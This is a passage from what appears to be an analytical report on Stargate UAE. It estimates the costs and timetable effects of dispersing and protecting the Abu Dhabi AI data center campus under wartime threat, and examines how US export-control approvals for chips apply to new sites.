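| Original cost | $120 billion ($30 billion per gigawatt) | $188 billion ($47 billion per gigawatt) |
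| Extra grid connections | $0.6 billion (40 percent more than $1.5 billion) | $7.8 billion (80 percent more than $9.8 billion) |
| Links between sites | $0.1 billion (1,000 kilometers) | $0.5 billion (2,000 kilometers) |
| Lost bulk savings | $0.5 billion (1 percent of buildings) | $2.9 billion (5 percent of buildings) |
| Spare computing capacity | None | $23.5 billion (500 megawatts) |
| Walls and server protection | $2.4 billion (5 percent of buildings) | $13.2 billion (7 percent of original cost) |
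| Spare power and cooling | $1.4 billion (a tenth of a second set) | $14 billion (a full second set) |
| Underground halls | $0.5 billion (one site) | $6 billion (four sites at $1.5 billion) |
| Air defense | $0.4 billion ($50 million per site) | $5.6 billion ($200 million per site, plus four $1 billion batteries) |
| **Total added** | **$5.9 billion (5 percent)** | **$73.5 billion (39 percent)** |

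The high case is unlikely because it assumes the most expensive choice for every item. Dropping the spare computing capacity and applying the 7 percent to the buildings alone would reduce the added cost to about $41 billion, or 22 percent. An increase of 5 to 20 percent seems most likely, since few owners would buy a full second set of generators and coolers for computing work that can be delayed.

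The choice of chips could change the bill by $68 billion, the difference between the two original costs. That is almost as much as the high case adds for dispersal and protection.

Protection accounts for $4.7 billion of the $5.9 billion in the low case. A 100-megawatt building and its chips cost about $3 billion at the lower rate, so protection would pay for itself if it saved two such buildings from destruction.

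Neither estimate includes power stations, staff, insurance, interest or the cost of delay. If G42 borrowed half of the $120 billion and lenders charged one percentage point more because of the war, it would pay an extra $0.6 billion a year. If it repaid none of the loan for ten years, the extra interest would total $6 billion, about as much as the low estimate.

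## How the change affects the timetable

At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled for US data centers, a one-year delay to all 4 gigawatts of the later phases would cost about $22 billion, nearly four times the low estimate for dispersal and protection. It is hard to judge whether the change will cause such a delay, because most of the project never had a public timetable.

### The first 200 megawatts

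When the partners launched Stargate UAE in May 2025, they expected its first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae. In January 2026 Digital Watch reported that the "first phase" was due in the third quarter. That must mean the first 200 megawatts, since nobody expected the whole gigawatt so soon. By June the date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that the first 200 megawatts remained on track for the fourth quarter.

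Khazna was on track by the original schedule but behind the January one. The move from the third quarter to the fourth could be a delay of a few days or almost six months. The war is an obvious possible cause, because it began between the two statements and the builders had to add protection for their workers. But nobody involved has publicly blamed it, and large construction projects often run a quarter late in peacetime.

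No report of the block opening had appeared by 7 December 2026. On 17 November IT Business Net still described it as "supposed to be live this year". The block had probably not opened, because G42 was keen to publicize its progress in 2025, although an operator that Iran has threatened might switch on its computers without announcing it.

Even if Khazna meets its December deadline, OpenAI could still wait until 2027 for the full 100,000 or so chips. A developer can deliver a building with working power and cooling before the tenant has installed and tested them all.

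### The other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE

The only known target for the rest of the first phase comes from Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi. In October 2025 he said the company aimed to finish "the entire cluster within the next three years", or by October 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The National took him to mean the 1-gigawatt cluster, which the article describes as having five phases. That fits five blocks of 200 megawatts. Al Naqbi could have meant the whole campus, since he had just mentioned the 10-square-mile site, but 5 gigawatts in three years would be far more than Khazna had ever built.

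It was a loose target. *New update on Stargate UAE*, Varghese's Gulf News report on G42's announcement that month, describes the full timeline as "yet to be confirmed". Al Naqbi also expected to spend the next 18 to 24 months, until at least April 2027, building "the first operational campus". Since G42 was promising the first block in 2026, he was probably describing something larger.

The October 2028 target is demanding but possible. If the first block opens at the end of 2026, it will have taken about 19 months from the launch. If each of the other four takes as long, Khazna has to start all of them by about March 2027 to meet the target. Building them one after another would take until 2033. As of November 2025, Khazna had apparently not started any of the four.

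Khazna should be able to build the later blocks faster because it can reuse the design and the workforce. In China, the energy company Envision finished the 120-megawatt first stage of an 800-megawatt AI campus in less than a year, according to Yeni Akit's *Çin’de 800 megavatlık yapay zekâ veri merkezinin ilk etabı tamamlandı* (2026) ("First stage of 800-megawatt AI data center in China completed"). The comparison is imperfect because Envision was not building under missile fire.

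G42 (2025) announced that it had completed "procurement of all long-lead equipment", meaning the items that take longest to be delivered. This probably covered only the first block, which was the part G42 was building. If it covered the whole gigawatt, Khazna has already finished one of the slowest steps.

Crews can protect the first phase without delaying it much by putting up outer walls and nets around finished buildings while the computers run. Changing the halls themselves would be easiest in the four blocks that Khazna may not have started, but every month of redesign before the foundations go in makes the March 2027 date harder to meet.

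### No public date for the later phases

In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the 5-gigawatt total without a completion date, and neither G42 nor the Emirati government appears to have given one since. The later phases also had no confirmed tenants.

The later phases have no published schedule, but dispersal could still make them open later than they would have on the original site. The review had probably lasted about nine months by December, but if G42 had no tenant ready to sign, it may have lost very little by waiting.

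### The steps for a new site

No timetable for a new site is public. The durations below are assumptions for a 500-megawatt site, not quotes from suppliers or Emirati utilities. They account for the long waits for electrical equipment that developers in many countries faced in 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Assumed range | Used in the example | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing land, surveys and permits | 3–12 months | 6 months | When officials approve a plan |
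| Grid connection | 18–48 months | 30 months | When the site is known |
| Large transformers | 24–48 months | 36 months | Before the site is known, if the design is standard |
| Building above ground | 18–24 months | 21 months | When the land is ready |
| Excavation for underground halls | 6–12 extra months | 9 months | When the land is ready |
| Ordering and delivering chips | 6–12 months | 9 months | During construction |
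| Installation and testing | 3–6 months | 4 months | When the halls have power and cooling |

Excluding excavation, these steps would take 106 months, almost nine years, if done one after another. Developers shorten this by overlapping the steps. In October 2025, the structural work at Stargate UAE was well advanced while engineers were still finalizing the electrical and cooling systems, and factories were already making some of the modules.

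If the developer orders transformers on the first day and chooses the land by month 6, the building is ready in month 27, and the grid connection and transformers are ready in month 36. The chips arrive during construction. Installation and testing take four more months, so the site opens in month 40. If the developer orders transformers only after it has the land, the site opens in month 46.

In this example, building the hall underground would not delay its opening. Nine months of excavation would push the building's completion from month 27 to month 36, which is when the power arrives. Digging would delay the opening only if it took more than nine months or if the site already had power.

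A site next to a substation with spare capacity and working transformers could open in month 31, which could make it more attractive than a better-protected site without a good grid connection.

The original campus has the same advantage if its connection can already supply more than the first gigawatt. With the land chosen and the power available, another 500 megawatts could open there in about 25 months, 15 months sooner than at a new site. But if the campus also needed new transformers, the expansion would take 40 months there too, and building elsewhere would add no time.

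Building power stations could take longer than any of these steps. Buyers of large gas turbines may have to wait three to seven years, though this is another rough assumption. If the later phases depended on a new gas plant that took five years to order and build, a 500-megawatt site would open after 64 months whether it was on the old campus or in Fujairah. The UAE could shorten that wait with solar farms and batteries like Masdar's.

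### Whether several sites are faster than one

The first new capacity would probably open later with several sites than with one campus, but the last of it could open sooner. The table compares ways of building the 4 gigawatts in eight 500-megawatt parts. It uses the durations above and assumes that the power stations are ready, the original campus already has its grid connection, and the developer orders equipment for all the parts at the start.

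| Plan | First 500 megawatts open | Last 500 megawatts open |
|---|---|---|
| Original campus, one building start every six months | Month 25 | Month 67 |
| Eight sites, one building start every six months | Month 40 | Month 73 |
| Eight sites, two building starts every six months | Month 40 | Month 49 |
| Eight sites, all started at once | Month 40 | Month 40 |

At the same pace of construction, the eight sites finish six months later than the campus because the developer must first find land for each one. They finish before the campus only if splitting the project lets the developer build faster.

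Spreading the data centers across the country could speed up the project if something local is holding up the campus, such as a single overloaded substation or a lack of housing for workers. Smaller connections also help, because a grid that needs years of work to deliver 4 gigawatts to one place might have 500 megawatts to spare at several existing substations. And a mistake or a missile strike at one site would not stop work at the others.

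Most of the likely bottlenecks are national or global, though. Eight sites would draw on the same supply of electricians and transformers as one campus. They would also need more equipment, including seven extra power lines in the earlier example with 500-megawatt lines. If each line needed its own transformer and a manufacturer delivered one a month, delivery would take seven months longer.

The builder would also need more permits if the sites were in different emirates. It could reuse one standard hall design but would still have to adapt the foundations, cooling and defenses to each site. Starting all eight sites at once is therefore unlikely, but a well-funded state project might realistically start two every six months.

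### US approval covers companies, not sites

Companies also need a US license to send advanced American chips to the UAE, although the US eased its export controls on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a company needs no license if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no annual limit on the number of chips.

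The approvals do not depend on where the chips go within the UAE. The Commerce Department left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and did not include one for the American companies. Nothing in the rule ties G42 and Core42's chip approval to the Abu Dhabi campus, although the note that lets approved companies receive goods "at any of their addresses in the UAE" covers a separate license exception that they don't have. Choosing a new site should not by itself require a new approval.

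New sites may still have to meet American security standards. The rule doesn't specify any for the buildings, but earlier approvals required some Emirati companies to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects those measures to shape what US officials look for, according to its *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). If so, G42 would have to apply them at every site. Another law firm, Covington, says in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) that separate restrictions on Chinese military uses remain.

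G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become US companies by then or the department decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define "US companies". In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) ("Wall Street Journal: G42 explores selling shares to American investors"). Nobody outside the department can tell whether such a sale would be enough to make G42 a US company under the rule.

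The first block could get its chips before the deadline, but no new site could. In the 40-month example, a site approved in January 2027 would open in May 2030. G42 would need a renewed approval or an ordinary license by then, unless an American tenant received the chips itself. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date.

Who owns the chips therefore affects the timetable. If G42 owned them and OpenAI used them, as Epoch AI thinks likely for the first phase, OpenAI's approval alone would not be enough, because G42 would be the recipient. The rule extends the American companies' approvals to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna is not on the list, which shouldn't matter if it only provides the building, but it would probably need its own approval or a license to receive the chips.

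A company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. The department then has five days to tell the company and, if the answer is yes, starts the process of adding the company to the list. Even if that took several months, the developer could complete the process during construction, though a refusal would be a much bigger problem than the wait.

A policy change is the larger risk. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that earlier licenses for G42 were contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule on the day it took effect. Just Security says it is unclear what the United States got in return. The department issued the rule without a public comment period, so a later administration might be able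 to reverse it just as quickly. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, before a new site in the 40-month example would need its chips.

The rule could also affect how quickly G42 protects its sites. The approved American companies can import thermal cameras and some other security equipment under the separate exception, but G42 can't. It may have to apply for licenses or let its American tenants import the equipment.

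### Existing data centers as possible starting points

The UAE could save time by expanding data centers that already have land, power and fiber. No official or company has named any of them as part of the network, so the candidates below are only possibilities.

Khazna's own sites are the most natural candidates for the network. Hundt and colleagues report that the company is due to add 200 megawatts for Microsoft. They also list a $544 million data center that du is building with Microsoft and a $1 billion cloud expansion by AWS and e&. Those projects already have customers, so counting them as part of the network would not create any spare capacity.

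The data centers Khazna had before the campus total about 450 megawatts, so they would not replace one 500-megawatt site even if Khazna could empty them all. Many older halls couldn't take the newest equipment without a major refit, because racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips need liquid cooling and far more power than older racks. The land and grid connections next to these data centers are more useful than the halls. If the local substation had enough spare capacity, a new building beside an existing data center could open in about 25 months, as quickly as one on the original campus. Public sources do not show which sites have that capacity.

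Other companies' projects are less likely candidates. CairoScene's *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (2026) reports that Innovation City opened what it calls the UAE's first sovereign AI data center, meaning one under national control. Centix's planned 200-megawatt campus in Al Ain is closer to the necessary size. MEED's report on the campus is dated 07/12/2026, which could mean 12 July or 7 December. If it means July, the project was public two months before Reuters reported the change of plan, so a connection is less likely.
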